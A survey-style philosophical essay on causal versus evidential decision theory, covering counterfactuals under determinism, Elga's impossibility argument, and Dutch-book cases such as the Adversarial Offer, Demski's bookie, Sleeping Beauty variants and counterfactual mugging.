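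One response is to allow impossible worlds, as Daniel Nolan does. The closest world in which the agent acts otherwise then has exactly our past and our laws, even though that past and those laws together exclude her act. Williamson and Sandgren limit these worlds by counting each further impossibility as making a world less similar to ours. Without some limit, the closest world in which she fails to endorse D might be one where she both endorses it and doesn't, and she could still win there.

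The other way is to read the bet as about this world in particular. If the agent had acted otherwise, different laws would have held, but it would still be true that the regularities in D are laws of the world we actually live in. If a critic stipulates that the bet is not about this world in particular, Williamson and Sandgren answer that the columns would depend on the agent's act, so she does not face a coherent decision. This is a form of the no-decision reply, though they doubt that a rational agent should be able to make such a bet.

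Williamson and Sandgren use a bet on history to object to Dorr's account, which might seem simpler because it also keeps the laws fixed. In their example, a scientist who is certain of determinism has excellent evidence that the universe was once in a particular exact state. If the past would have been different had she acted otherwise, she can reason about this hypothesis just as the earlier agent reasoned about D, and CDT again permits her to deny something she is almost sure of.

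If neither the past nor the laws vary with the agent's act, however, CDT must recommend Suzie's Bet 1, which pays more whether or not P is true. Williamson and Sandgren admit this and give other cases in which their repair is not enough. In one, a physicist tells the agent betting on D that if D is true, it determines that she will not endorse it. She then cannot win by endorsing D, but CDT still recommends endorsing it because her credence in D is unchanged.

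In another case, a bet costs $10 if the agent actually takes it and pays $100 if she actually doesn't. When the bet is about this world in particular and her credence that she will take it is b, accepting has a causal value of 100 − 110b dollars. At b = 0.1, that value is $89, even though she is certain to lose $10 if she accepts. Williamson and Sandgren therefore combine their counterfactuals with SDT, which excludes the impossible win and values accepting at −$10. Their counterfactuals make CDT treat the laws sensibly, but without SDT, CDT still gives ruled-out outcomes their full causal weight.

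### McNamara's appeal to context

McNamara thinks that whether to hold fixed the past or the laws varies from one counterfactual to another. Suppose you decline a bet on heads while an indeterministic coin is in the air, and it lands heads. Most people agree that you would have won if you had accepted, even though this means holding fixed how the coin landed, which happened after you declined. On McNamara's view, we hold fixed the answer to whatever question is salient, as long as the answer does not causally depend on the act.

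In a decision, the columns of the table are usually the possible answers to the question. Each answer must settle what each act would yield and be compatible with every act. In Newcomb's problem, the question is how much money the opaque box contains, so CDT recommends taking both boxes. In the bet on the laws, the question is whether D is true, so CDT recommends endorsing D.

Suzie can't hold fixed both whether P is true and whether the laws hold, because together they settle which bet she takes. If the laws hold, Bet 1 loses $1 and Bet 2 wins $1. McNamara proposes that she hold neither fixed, and count every way of ranking the worlds by similarity as acceptable. Using recent work on conditionals, he shows that her credence that an outcome would result from an act then equals her credence in the outcome given the act. CDT then agrees with EDT in this case and recommends Bet 2. If she is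 certain of the laws, she loses $1 in every world she leaves open in which she takes Bet 1, so it doesn't matter which of those worlds is closest.

On Lewis's account, whether the laws hold depends on what Suzie does, so the columns of her decision table could not be based on whether they hold. McNamara can answer that he requires only that the columns be causally independent of what she does, and that she does not cause the laws to hold or fail. He explains counterfactuals partly in terms of causation, whereas Lewis explained causation in terms of counterfactuals.

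McNamara's theory removes ruled-out outcomes, although he does not set out to do so. He takes the relevant worlds to be those the agent leaves open, and none of these contains a ruled-out outcome. If the agent is certain that the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right, she leaves open no world in which she takes both boxes and finds the million. The question about the money then fails McNamara's requirement that each answer be compatible with every act. With no other question to hold fixed, his theory again agrees with EDT that she should take one box. For the same reason, it implies that the smoker whose gene would settle her choice should abstain. His theory therefore protects agents from certain loss in a single decision, but it shares some of the SDT verdicts that causal theorists found hard to accept.

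### Gallow and Hedden

On Gallow's semantics, two conditionals are true: if you had chosen differently, nothing would have violated the laws, and if you had chosen differently, the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same. Combined, they would describe an impossible situation, in which the same initial conditions and the same deterministic laws led to a different choice. Gallow allows for rejecting the combination when he suggests that an agent might control whether the initial conditions and the laws both hold, although she controls neither alone. In the blog post *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, Schwarz explains how the theory is meant to keep both conditionals and why it does not convince him.

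If CDT uses Gallow's counterfactuals, it should endorse D, since the laws would have been the same whatever the agent did. It should also endorse a well-supported hypothesis about the initial conditions, a result that Dorr's account cannot guarantee. But P is also a fact about the distant past. If we hold it fixed when we evaluate Suzie's bets, Bet 1 still seems better by $9, and the outcomes she has ruled out still account for the difference.

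Hedden keeps the counterfactuals unchanged and gives up the causal part of causal decision theory. In *Counterfactual Decision Theory*, he argues that an outcome can depend on an agent's act without being caused by it, and that this dependence is what matters for choice. McNamara adapts one of his cases. An agent who is certain of determinism must choose between two bets on whether the past and the laws, whatever they are, determine that she takes the first bet. The first bet wins $1 if they do and loses $10 if they don't. The second wins $10 if they do and loses $1 if they don't.

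Hedden claims that several versions of CDT recommend the second bet, because she can't cause the past or the laws to be different, and the second bet does better whether or not they determine that she takes the first. McNamara suspects that some of these versions give no advice. On counterfactuals that let history differ with her choice, she should take the first bet. If she took it, the past and the laws would determine that she did, and she would win $1. If she took the second, they would not determine that she took the first, and she would lose $1.

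Hedden's approach is less helpful when a bet concerns only the past or only the laws. If the laws would have differed, the approach permits denying D and recommends Bet 1 to Suzie. If history would have differed, it recommends endorsing D and taking Bet 2, but it also lets the scientist deny her well-supported hypothesis about the past. In each case, an outcome that the agent has ruled out makes some bet attractive.

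### Elga's argument

Elga shows that this pattern doesn't depend on which theories philosophers have tried so far. He considers every theory that values an act by an average weighted by the agent's credences on the supposition that she performs the act. EDT and most versions of CDT have this form and differ only in the kind of supposition they use.

He adds a second decision to the bet on the laws. Let H be the proposition that the state of the world at the first moment of 1900, together with D, entails that the agent raises her hand now. The agent has the same credences and options as before, but she gets M if H is true, plus a smaller amount T if she does not raise her hand. This is Newcomb's problem with H in place of the money in the opaque box. Not raising her hand is better by T whether or not H is true, so a causal theorist should recommend it for any positive M and T.

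These are the weights such a theory could use:

| | H and D | H, not D | D, not H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise hand | a | b | 0 | c |
| Don't raise hand | 0 | d | e | f |

If H and D are both true, she raises her hand, so the combination of H and D gets weight 0 when she supposes that she doesn't raise it. The other zero has a similar explanation.

In the bet on the laws, endorsing D has value a and denying it has value d + f. Endorsing is better only if a is greater than d + f. In the second decision, raising her hand is worth M(a + b) and not raising it is worth Md + T. Not raising it can be better for every M and T, however small T is compared with M, only if a + b is no greater than d. Putting these together gives

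a > d + f ≥ d ≥ a + b ≥ a,

which is impossible. No theory of this form can recommend both endorsing D and, in effect, taking both boxes.

The two zeros mark ruled-out outcomes, and the proof depends on them. Someone who allows impossible worlds can give those cells positive weight and keep both verdicts. But as we saw, an agent who gives fixed positive weight to a ruled-out outcome will accept some bet that she is certain to lose. So no weighted-average theory that is immune to such bets can keep both of Elga's verdicts. Elga counts SDT and Kment's account among the theories that give up two-boxing on the past. He also mentions Ralph Wedgwood's benchmark theory, which keeps both verdicts but is not of the form he considers, and the possibility of supposing acts differently in different decisions, which is close to what McNamara later proposed. Elga is a causal decision theorist, and he says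 he wishes he did not have to choose.

### Fusco's reply

Fusco objects that Elga uses the same credences in both decisions. An agent may begin with the same credences, but when she learns what the prizes are, she starts to lean towards one of her acts. If she trusts a predictor, this changes her credences about what the predictor foresaw. By the time she acts, she may have different credences in the two decisions.

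In Fusco's example, you live in Hoboken and can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. A predictor left $10 in Hoboken if she predicted that you would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she predicted that you would go. Suppose you are certain that she is right and have credence 0.25 that you will go. Under CDT, the expected value of staying is initially 0.75 × $10 = $7.50, and that of going is 0.25 × $15 = $3.75. If you follow Skyrms's theory of deliberation, you become steadily surer that you will stay.

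Now suppose another predictor put $20 in your bank account if she foresaw that you would stay, and $5 is waiting in Secaucus whatever she foresaw. Going is better by $5 whatever your credences, so you become surer that you will go. You started both decisions with the same credences but ended with different ones. Fusco thinks that an agent can likewise come to endorse D in the bet on the laws and decline to raise her hand in the other decision. If she faces both decisions at once, she has a new problem in which their payoffs are added together, and not raising her hand still dominates only if T is larger than the prize for being right about D.

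On Fusco's theory, unlike Skyrms's, what an agent may do does not depend on where her deliberation starts. The theory permits any act whose causal value does not fall below that of another as the agent becomes certain she will perform it. Going to Secaucus and staying both meet this condition, even though you are certain from the start that going will get you $15 and staying only $10. Under the exclusion rule you should go, but Fusco's theory also permits you to stay.

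Another of Elga's results, about a single decision, also raises a difficulty for her reply. Suppose the agent holds both H and D fixed, so that neither becomes more or less likely when the agent supposes one act instead of the other. Then a + b = d and a = e. Since d + e + f = 1, 2a + b + f = 1, so a is at most 1/2. But a is now the agent's credence in D, which is above 1/2 in this case.

Fusco requires an agent to hold fixed whatever she is certain she does not causally influence, which in Elga's cases includes both H and D. Fusco also accepts the two zeros. So if the agent continues to think D more likely than not, she cannot meet these conditions in the bet on the laws, whatever else changes as she deliberates. Fusco declines to say whether the past or the laws would have been different, and argues that what to do in New Jersey does not depend on the answer. She is right about New Jersey,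 because the payoffs there depend only on the prediction and the act. But in the bet on the laws, the value of denying D depends on whether D would still have been true.

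## Dutch books that remain when nothing is ruled out

The exclusion rule protects an agent from certain loss in a single decision, but it drops only outcomes that she is certain will not occur. If someone predicts her choices only a little better than chance, she can't rule out any outcome, so the rule drops nothing. If she then weights the outcomes causally, the predictor can sell her bets that lose money on average, and with a second decision he can make her loss certain.

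### The Adversarial Offer

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, describe a seller with two boxes, each priced at $1. A buyer may take one box or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy, and both of them think that her prediction has a 75% chance of being right. The buyer has no randomising device that could surprise her. His net gains are these:

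| | She predicted box 1 | She predicted box 2 | She predicted neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy box 1 | −$1 | $2 | $2 |
| Buy box 2 | $2 | −$1 | $2 |
| Buy neither | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be his credences in the three predictions. Box 1 holds money with probability p₂ + p₀, and box 2 with probability p₁ + p₀. These probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one is 1/2 or more. By CDT's calculation, buying one of the boxes therefore has an expected gain of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so CDT recommends buying one.

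But if he buys a box, the chance that it holds money is only 0.25, so his expected gain is 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25. EDT uses this figure and recommends buying neither box. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that the buyer also accepts this figure as soon as he has paid, since his purchase is evidence that the box is empty.

The seller needs to predict only slightly better than chance. If she is right with probability 1/2 + ε, she makes a profit on average with any prize between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε). With 51% accuracy, she could offer $2.02. CDT would expect a net gain of at least a cent from buying one of the boxes, and she would make about a cent per sale on average.

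### How much the exclusion rule prevents

Suppose the buyer is certain that the prediction is right. He has then ruled out both outcomes in which buying box 1 gains him $2, and both in which buying box 2 does. The only outcome he has not ruled out for either purchase is losing $1, so under the exclusion rule he buys neither box. CDT still recommends buying one, even though he is certain that doing so would lose him $1.

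Under SDT, the prediction is a reason to exclude the $2 gains only if the past and the laws guarantee that it is right. Otherwise the gains remain under consideration, as the corresponding outcomes do in Newcomb's problem, and the agent buys a box.

If the seller's predictions are 99% accurate, every outcome in the table can be live. Under the strict standard, SDT then gives the same values as CDT and recommends a purchase that loses the buyer $0.97 on average. A threshold of 0.95 might let him exclude the gains, if his remaining doubt is about whether the laws guarantee the prediction. That threshold doesn't help him against the original seller, who is wrong a quarter of the time.

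Kment's account can do better, because it takes in the possibility that something has already settled the purchase. Suppose, for illustration, that the buyer has credence d that the past and the laws determine which box he buys, split evenly between the boxes, and that otherwise his choice is open. Where his choice is determined, the seller is right 75% of the time. Where it is open, she is equally likely to have predicted either box. The chance of money in a box, on the assumption that he could lawfully buy it, is then

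(0.125d + 0.5(1 − d)) / (1 − d/2).

When d exceeds 0.8, this falls below 1/3, the chance at which the box is worth its price. So a buyer declines if he is confident enough that his choice is predetermined. If he thinks his choice is probably open, he buys a box and loses money on average.

### Paying to avoid one's own choice

An expected loss is weaker evidence against CDT than a certain loss, because the two sides disagree about how to calculate expectations. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore add an earlier stage. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and plans to offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she tells the buyer that if he pays her $0.20, she will not offer them. She has not tried to predict whether he will pay, and he cannot commit on Monday to a choice on Tuesday.

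On Monday, CDT treats Tuesday's purchase like any other event outside the buyer's present control. He knows that he will buy a box if he gets the chance, and that it will probably be empty, so he expects to lose $0.25. CDT therefore recommends paying $0.20 instead. He is then certain to lose $0.20, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

The exclusion rule protects an agent only when declining is worth $0, so it does not help the buyer. Declining Monday's offer is worth −$0.25 to him because of what he expects to do on Tuesday. He would still pay if he used EDT on Monday but knew he would use CDT on Tuesday. A buyer who used SDT on both days would also pay, because a 75% accurate prediction leaves no outcome for SDT to exclude.

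The scheme would not count as a Dutch book if the seller knew more than the buyer. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that someone else can make the prediction and fill the boxes. The seller then never looks inside and knows only what the buyer knows.

### Turning down a free $1,000

Arif Ahmed's *Frustration and Delay* applies the same mechanism to a gift. A contestant must take box A or box B. A brain scan that is at least 99% accurate has predicted which box she will take, and the organisers have put $1,000,000 in the other one. Before choosing a box, she may also accept an unconditional gift of $1,000. Accepting it affects neither the contents of the boxes nor which box she takes.

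Suppose that she is equally confident of ending up with either box, and that the scan is exactly 99% accurate. Under CDT, taking either box now is worth 0.5 × 1,000,000 = $500,000. If she takes the $1,000 first, CDT treats her later choice of box as an event that the scan has probably predicted, because that choice is no longer one of her present options. Accepting the money is therefore worth 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $11,000, so she turns it down. Under EDT, taking a box now is worth $10,000 and taking the $1,000 first is worth $11,000.

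Ahmed proves that the result holds however she divides her credence between the boxes. The causal values of taking A now and taking B now add up to at least $978,000 more than twice the value of taking the $1,000 first, so at least one of them is higher than the value of taking the $1,000 first.

He objects that CDT recommends refusing the $1,000 here, even though taking it makes no difference to whether one also gets the million. Causal theorists give that same reason for two-boxing. If the scan were infallible, an agent who drops ruled-out outcomes would value each box at nothing and accept the $1,000, but when it is 99% accurate she has no ruled-out outcomes to drop.

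### Demski's argument

In both cases an act's causal value, U(A), differs from its evidential value, V(A). Abram Demski argues that a bookie can exploit any such difference. In the first version of his argument, *Dutch-Booking CDT*, the agent makes one bet as part of her decision, when CDT uses causal values, and another just afterwards, when she has learned what she chose.

He uses a problem called Death in Damascus, in which Death predicts where the agent will be and waits for her there. She may stay or run, and she is equally confident of each. While choosing, she gives herself a 50% chance of escaping by either act, so she will buy a side bet that costs 1 and pays 3 if she escapes, for an expected gain of 0.5. Once she has chosen, she expects to die, so she will accept 0.5 in return for a promise to pay 3 if she escapes. The two payments of 3 cancel, and she loses 0.5 whether she lives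 or dies.

Our own example uses Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is 99% accurate and an agent whose credence that the opaque box is full is 0.5. As she takes both boxes, a bookie offers her a ticket for $45 that pays $100 if the opaque box is full. The ticket has a causal value of $50, so she buys it. After she has taken both boxes, but before she looks inside, her credence that the opaque box is full is 0.01, so the ticket is worth $1 to her. The bookie offers her $2 for it and she sells. She has lost $43 whether or not the box is full, and she never ruled out any outcome.

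But if she foresees the sale, she will not buy the ticket. She can work out that buying and then selling it costs her $43 in every state, and CDT does not recommend that. Demski avoids this problem by having the bookie make his second offer whether or not the agent accepted the first. In the example, the bookie pays $2 to anyone who promises him $100 if the box is full. Once she has taken both boxes, she will make that promise with or without a ticket, because she expects it to cost her only $1.

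| | Opaque box is full | Opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the ticket, then make the promise | −$43 | −$43 |
| Make the promise only | −$98 | $2 |
| Do neither | $0 | $0 |

When she chooses, doing neither looks best to her, but she knows that she will make the promise. CDT values making it with the ticket at −$43 and without the ticket at −$48. So she buys the ticket knowing what will follow, much as the buyer on Monday paid to stay away from the boxes.

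A causal theorist might also deny that the agent would have credence 0.5 that the box is full. If she knows that she follows CDT, she already expects to take both boxes. Let t be her credence that she will. Her credence that the box is full is then 0.99(1 − t) + 0.01t, and the ticket is worth 99 − 98t dollars to her as she chooses. When t is 0.9, the ticket is worth $10.80, and the bookie can still make a profit. As t approaches 1, the ticket's value falls to $1, which is its value after the choice, and the scheme stops working.

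This reply works for someone who is certain that she will take both boxes. But for her, taking both boxes has the same causal and evidential value, so she is safe because she meets Demski's condition for the act she performs. The reply does not extend to Death in Damascus or the Adversarial Offer, where an agent who becomes more confident that she will perform one act finds that another looks better. Demski adds that a theory of rational choice should also give good advice to agents who do not know what they will do.

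### The revised version

Demski has since replaced this argument with a more general one, in which the bookie sells the agent a bet before the decision and buys it back during the decision. It applies to any act A that the agent may perform and for which U(A) differs from V(A). Suppose that V(A) is higher. The bookie offers a bet that is void unless the agent does A. If she does A and gets an outcome worth u, the bet pays her u − U(A), which may be negative.

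Before the decision, she expects the bet to bring her

Cr(A) · (V(A) − U(A)),

which is positive, so she will pay some small amount 2d for it. During the decision, she judges each act by its causal value. Together with A, the bet is now worth U(A) − U(A) = 0, and with any other act it is void. If the bookie offers her d to give it up, she does better by accepting, whichever act she chooses, and she has lost d. If U(A) is the higher value, he reverses the payments. If she foresees the second deal, he can again offer it to her whether or not she bought the first bet.

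The argument applies to SDT as much as to CDT. In the earlier example with states N1, N2 and D, the agent had credence 0.45 that she would take A1. SDT valued A1 at 50 and EDT valued it at 90. The bet pays her 50 if she takes A1 in N1 and costs her 50 if she takes A1 in N2. Beforehand, she expects to gain 0.405 × 50 − 0.045 × 50 = 18 from the bet, so she pays 2 for it. When she chooses, SDT gives N1 and N2 equal weight for A1, so she values the bet at nothing and sells it for 1. She loses money even though SDT had already removed the outcome she was certain not to get.

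So an agent needs more than the exclusion rule to avoid this kind of diachronic Dutch book. It must also assign the same value as EDT to every act it gives positive credence. Demski thinks a good account of what would happen if the agent acted differently would produce matching values by itself, and he does not conclude that EDT is the right theory.

The bookie cannot gain more than Cr(A) times the gap between the two values, so an agent who is very unlikely to do A loses very little, and one who is certain not to do it loses nothing. The argument is therefore open to dispute when A is improbable. One commenter on the first version describes an agent who nearly always takes the left path and takes the right one mainly when a cosmic ray has damaged it. Taking the right path is then evidence of damage but does not cause it. The commenter objects that a bet large enough to make the right path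 attractive would destroy this correlation and so remove the loss. Demski replies by making the bets too small to affect the choice of path. This preserves the bookie's profit, but it is odd to require an undamaged agent to value the right path as if choosing it would mean that a cosmic ray had struck.

A causal theorist can also question whether the agent should trade at causal values while she deliberates. On his view, U(A) measures how good an act is, not what she believes will happen. But the argument requires only that CDT recommends the act that includes giving up the bet, and that she loses money by following this recommendation.

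### Randomising and ratifiability

Some defences of CDT begin by making the buyer harder to predict. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that the seller only has to predict the buyer slightly better than chance, and people are seldom too unpredictable for that. They cite an online rock-paper-scissors program that by October 2020 had reportedly played some 2.2 million rounds and won 61% more than it had lost. If the buyer is a deterministic program, anyone with its source code can predict it perfectly.

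The buyer could instead toss a coin to choose a box. If the seller cannot predict how it lands, the box he buys has at least an even chance of holding $3, and he gains $0.50 or more on average. But CDT never strictly prefers tossing the coin. At best it is indifferent between the coin and the box that looks better, and an extra cent in box 1 may end that indifference. The seller can also watch for a coin and empty both boxes if she sees one. Randomising then causes a loss, so CDT advises the buyer to choose without the coin, as in the original offer.

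Ratifiability is a stricter test than having the highest causal value. An act is ratifiable if it would still look best by CDT's own standard once the agent knew she would perform it. Two-boxing in Newcomb's problem is ratifiable. In the Adversarial Offer, no act is ratifiable if the buyer has no coin to randomise with. If he knew he would take one box, he would prefer the other, and if he knew he would take neither, he would think both were probably full and so would prefer to buy one. If he has a coin the seller can't predict, choosing the boxes with equal probability is ratifiable and makes money. But if the seller leaves both boxes empty whenever she predicts that he will randomise, no act is ratifiable.

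### Imprecise credences and risk

Another way to change CDT is to drop the assumption that the buyer has a single credence in each prediction. Suppose he considers two probability distributions. One gives box 1 a 25% chance of holding money and box 2 a 75% chance, and the other reverses these. If he judges each act by the distribution on which it does worst, each box is worth −$0.25 and he buys neither. He still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because two-boxing is better by $1,000 on every distribution. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider this a promising change, since it keeps causal dominance and avoids the loss. However, an agent with such credences may refuse both of two complementary bets, even though an ordinary expected-utility maximiser would accept at least one of them.

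Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, defends CDT in a similar case from Jack Spencer and Ian Wells, in which the agent has a safe option. He argues that CDT recommends the risky option only if the agent is risk-neutral. Causal theorists can therefore adopt a risk-averse version of CDT or, if they think risk aversion is irrational, reject the intuition that the agent should play safe.

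In the Adversarial Offer, risk aversion protects the buyer best when the seller is a mediocre predictor. If her predictions are 75% accurate, she profits only if the prize is under $4. If they are 99% accurate, she could put $90 in a box and still profit. The buyer would then think he had a roughly even chance of gaining $89 or losing $1, and only an extremely cautious person would refuse. Yet he would lose 10 cents per purchase on average.

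### Schwarz's reply

In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz rejects the version of CDT that buys a box. He objects that the argument uses the buyer's credences before he deliberates, whereas an act should have the highest expected utility at the time of choice. No act in the Adversarial Offer meets this condition, so the buyer should remain undecided. If the seller cannot foresee how this indecision will end, the buyer makes a profit on average. He then has no reason to pay $0.20 on Monday, and he does better than someone who follows EDT and buys nothing.

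Even indecision is unstable if the seller can foresee how it will end. Schwarz finds buying neither box intuitively better than buying one, but he could understand someone saying that rationality gives no guidance here. Paying $0.20 may then be reasonable for someone who expects to foolishly buy a box on Tuesday. On this view, CDT does not endorse every choice in the sequence that produces the loss. But it also no longer tells the buyer how to avoid the loss on Tuesday, which buying neither box would do.

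Schwarz also doubts that an agent's successive choices should add up to the best available plan. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* he discusses Ahmed's Newcomb Insurance. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque one holds $100 if a reliable predictor foresaw one-boxing. After choosing, but before seeing the contents, the agent must bet either that the prediction was right, which wins $25 or loses $75, or that it was wrong, which wins $75 or loses $25.

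| | Predicted one box | Predicted both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet that the prediction is right | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet that it is wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet that the prediction is right | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet that it is wrong | $175 | −$25 |

Once she has made her choice, she is confident that the predictor foresaw it, so she bets that the prediction was right. This leaves the first and third rows. Each of the other two rows pays $50 more than one of these in both columns. On the version of CDT that Schwarz favours, she takes one box and wins $125, while knowing that taking both boxes and betting that the prediction was wrong would have paid $175.

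Schwarz does not count this against CDT. At each stage the agent controls only her present act, and should treat her later acts as she would another person's. Two people in a prisoner's dilemma who each do the best they can may also end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The comparison is imperfect because the prisoners want different things, whereas the agent wants the same total payoff throughout.

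Schwarz makes this point himself about a case of Gallow's. An agent takes one of three boxes and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one in a cycle. A reliable predictor has put nothing in the box she will end up with, $100 in the one after it and −$100 in the one before. Whichever box she holds, the next one is worth $100 more, so CDT recommends swapping. She ends up with an empty box, having paid $60. Schwarz thinks the set-up favours followers of EDT, as Newcomb's problem does, because the predictor leaves them a better first box. If the predictor is infallible, the exclusion rule recommends keeping the box, since $0 is then the only live outcome of keeping it and −$60 the only live outcome of swapping. If he is merely reliable, no outcome is ruled out, and the rule recommends swapping, as CDT does.

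For the version with the opt-out, Oesterheld and Conitzer ask what could justify the buyer's change of mind between Monday and Tuesday. In Newcomb's problem, CDT recommends committing to one-boxing before the predictor gathers his evidence and taking both boxes afterwards. That change is defensible because the agent has lost her influence over the contents in the meantime. The buyer loses no such influence between Monday and Tuesday, since the seller has already filled the boxes. He only goes from predicting his purchase to deciding on it.

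### Certain losses under EDT

EDT is safe from Demski's bookie because it values a bet the same way before and during a decision, but it is not safe from every Dutch book. In *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, Conitzer (2015) adapts the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which experimenters wake a woman once or twice, depending on a coin toss, and erase her memory in between.

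In Conitzer's variant, Beauty wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, and on Tuesday she does not remember waking on Monday. One fair coin decides whether her room on Monday is white or black. A second fair coin, with sides marked "grey" and "opposite", decides whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's color. Before the experiment, a bookie offers her a bet that costs 20 and pays 42 if the second coin lands on "grey". She accepts, since she expects to gain 1. Each time she wakes in a white or black room, he offers her another bet, which costs 24 and pays 33 if the second coin landed on "opposite".

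Suppose the room is white. It could be Monday with a grey room to follow, Monday with a black room to follow, or Tuesday after a black room. Her credence in each is 1/3, so she has credence 2/3 in "opposite". Nothing relevant distinguishes white from black, so if she accepts the bet now, that is strong evidence that she also accepts it in a black room. Under EDT she therefore expects to win 9 twice if the coin landed on "opposite", and accepting is worth

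(2/3) × 18 − (1/3) × 24 = 4.

She accepts, and for the same reason she accepts in a black room.

| | "Grey" | "Opposite" |
|---|---|---|
| Bet before the experiment | 22 | −20 |
| Bets in white and black rooms | −24 | 9 + 9 |
| Total | −2 | −2 |

CDT counts only the bet in front of her, values it at (2/3) × 9 − (1/3) × 24 = −2, and declines.

Conitzer's diagnosis is awkward for anyone who hopes to avoid certain loss by leaving out whatever the agent has ruled out. When Beauty wakes in a white room, she rules out a black room on Monday followed by a grey one on Tuesday, the only case in which accepting a bet in a black room loses money. She still counts the gains from her policy in black rooms but, correctly, no longer counts the loss. The exclusion rule does not apply, because her evidence rules out a whole state, not just one act's outcome in it.

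Beauty could avoid the Dutch book by denying that her choice in a white room is evidence about her choices in black rooms, but Conitzer replies that we can stipulate that the colour does not affect how she decides. He also describes a version without memory loss, in which two people with the same psychology bet from a joint account. The argument does not extend to cases where an act is evidence about a gene or a predictor, so someone could try to keep EDT for those.

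Followers of CDT also face Dutch books in versions of the Sleeping Beauty problem. In the original version, Beauty wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails. "Halfers" think that on waking she should have credence 1/2 in heads, and "thirders" think it should be 1/3. Christopher Hitchcock gave a Dutch book against halfers who follow CDT, and *A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (2020) adds one against thirders who follow it, in a generalised version of the problem. The paper argues that CDT fails because it lets the values of epistemically impossible outcomes influence a decision. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (Zhang 2026), which defends the halfers, also argues that CDT exposes thirders to a Dutch book. Sleeping Beauty cases therefore include losses from counting impossible outcomes, as well as the loss in Conitzer's variant, which arises after the agent has stopped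 counting one.

EDT can also recommend one choice in advance and another at the time. In the transparent Newcomb problem, the agent sees what is in both boxes before she chooses. Before she looks, committing to take only the box that may hold the million would be strong evidence that the million is there. With a 99% accurate predictor, the evidential values are the same as in the ordinary problem, so she would pay up to $979,000 to bind herself. After looking, she takes both boxes, because her choice is no longer evidence about contents she can see. Oesterheld and Conitzer defend this change of mind in the same way as CDT's in the ordinary problem, since an identifiable event, seeing the contents, occurs between the two decisions.

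### Choosing a plan in advance

An agent following either theory might avoid paying for commitments if it chose a whole plan at the start and then followed it. Oesterheld and Conitzer discuss such a version of CDT, which they call policy-CDT. In the Adversarial Offer with the opt-out, a plan to refuse both offers costs nothing and a plan to opt out costs $0.20, so the buyer never opts out. The original offer has only one decision, so a buyer who follows policy-CDT still buys a box and loses money on average.

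It is also unclear when a plan should begin. Suppose that the agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans her brain on Friday, and she faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If policy-CDT tells her to follow the plan that CDT would have had her commit to before her first decision, she takes one box, because a commitment on Thursday would still have influenced the scan. Without the peppermint decision, her first decision comes after the scan, and she takes both boxes. Oesterheld and Conitzer doubt that a causal theorist can let such a trivial choice determine how many boxes the agent takes.

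The problem known as counterfactual mugging separates planning from acting still more sharply. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, he gives her $10,000, provided that he predicted she would have paid on tails. Before the toss, and treating his prediction as certain to be right, the plan of paying is worth

0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950.

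The coin has now landed tails, and he asks for the money. The agent gives heads zero credence, so the $10,000 doesn't affect the calculation under CDT or EDT. Paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0 under both theories, so she refuses.

If she foresees before the toss that she will refuse, she has reason to pay for a device that forces her to hand over the $100. If the device costs $10, she ends up with $9,990 on heads and −$110 on tails, whereas someone who pays when asked ends up with $10,000 or −$100. She is $10 worse off either way, just as the buyer on Monday ended up 20 cents worse off than someone who refused both offers.

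A theory that evaluates plans can tell her to pay without the device. But when she pays, every live outcome of paying is a loss of $100, and declining would cost her nothing. By the test for single decisions, she accepts a certain loss, and the only reason for it is a prize that she could still have won when she made the plan.
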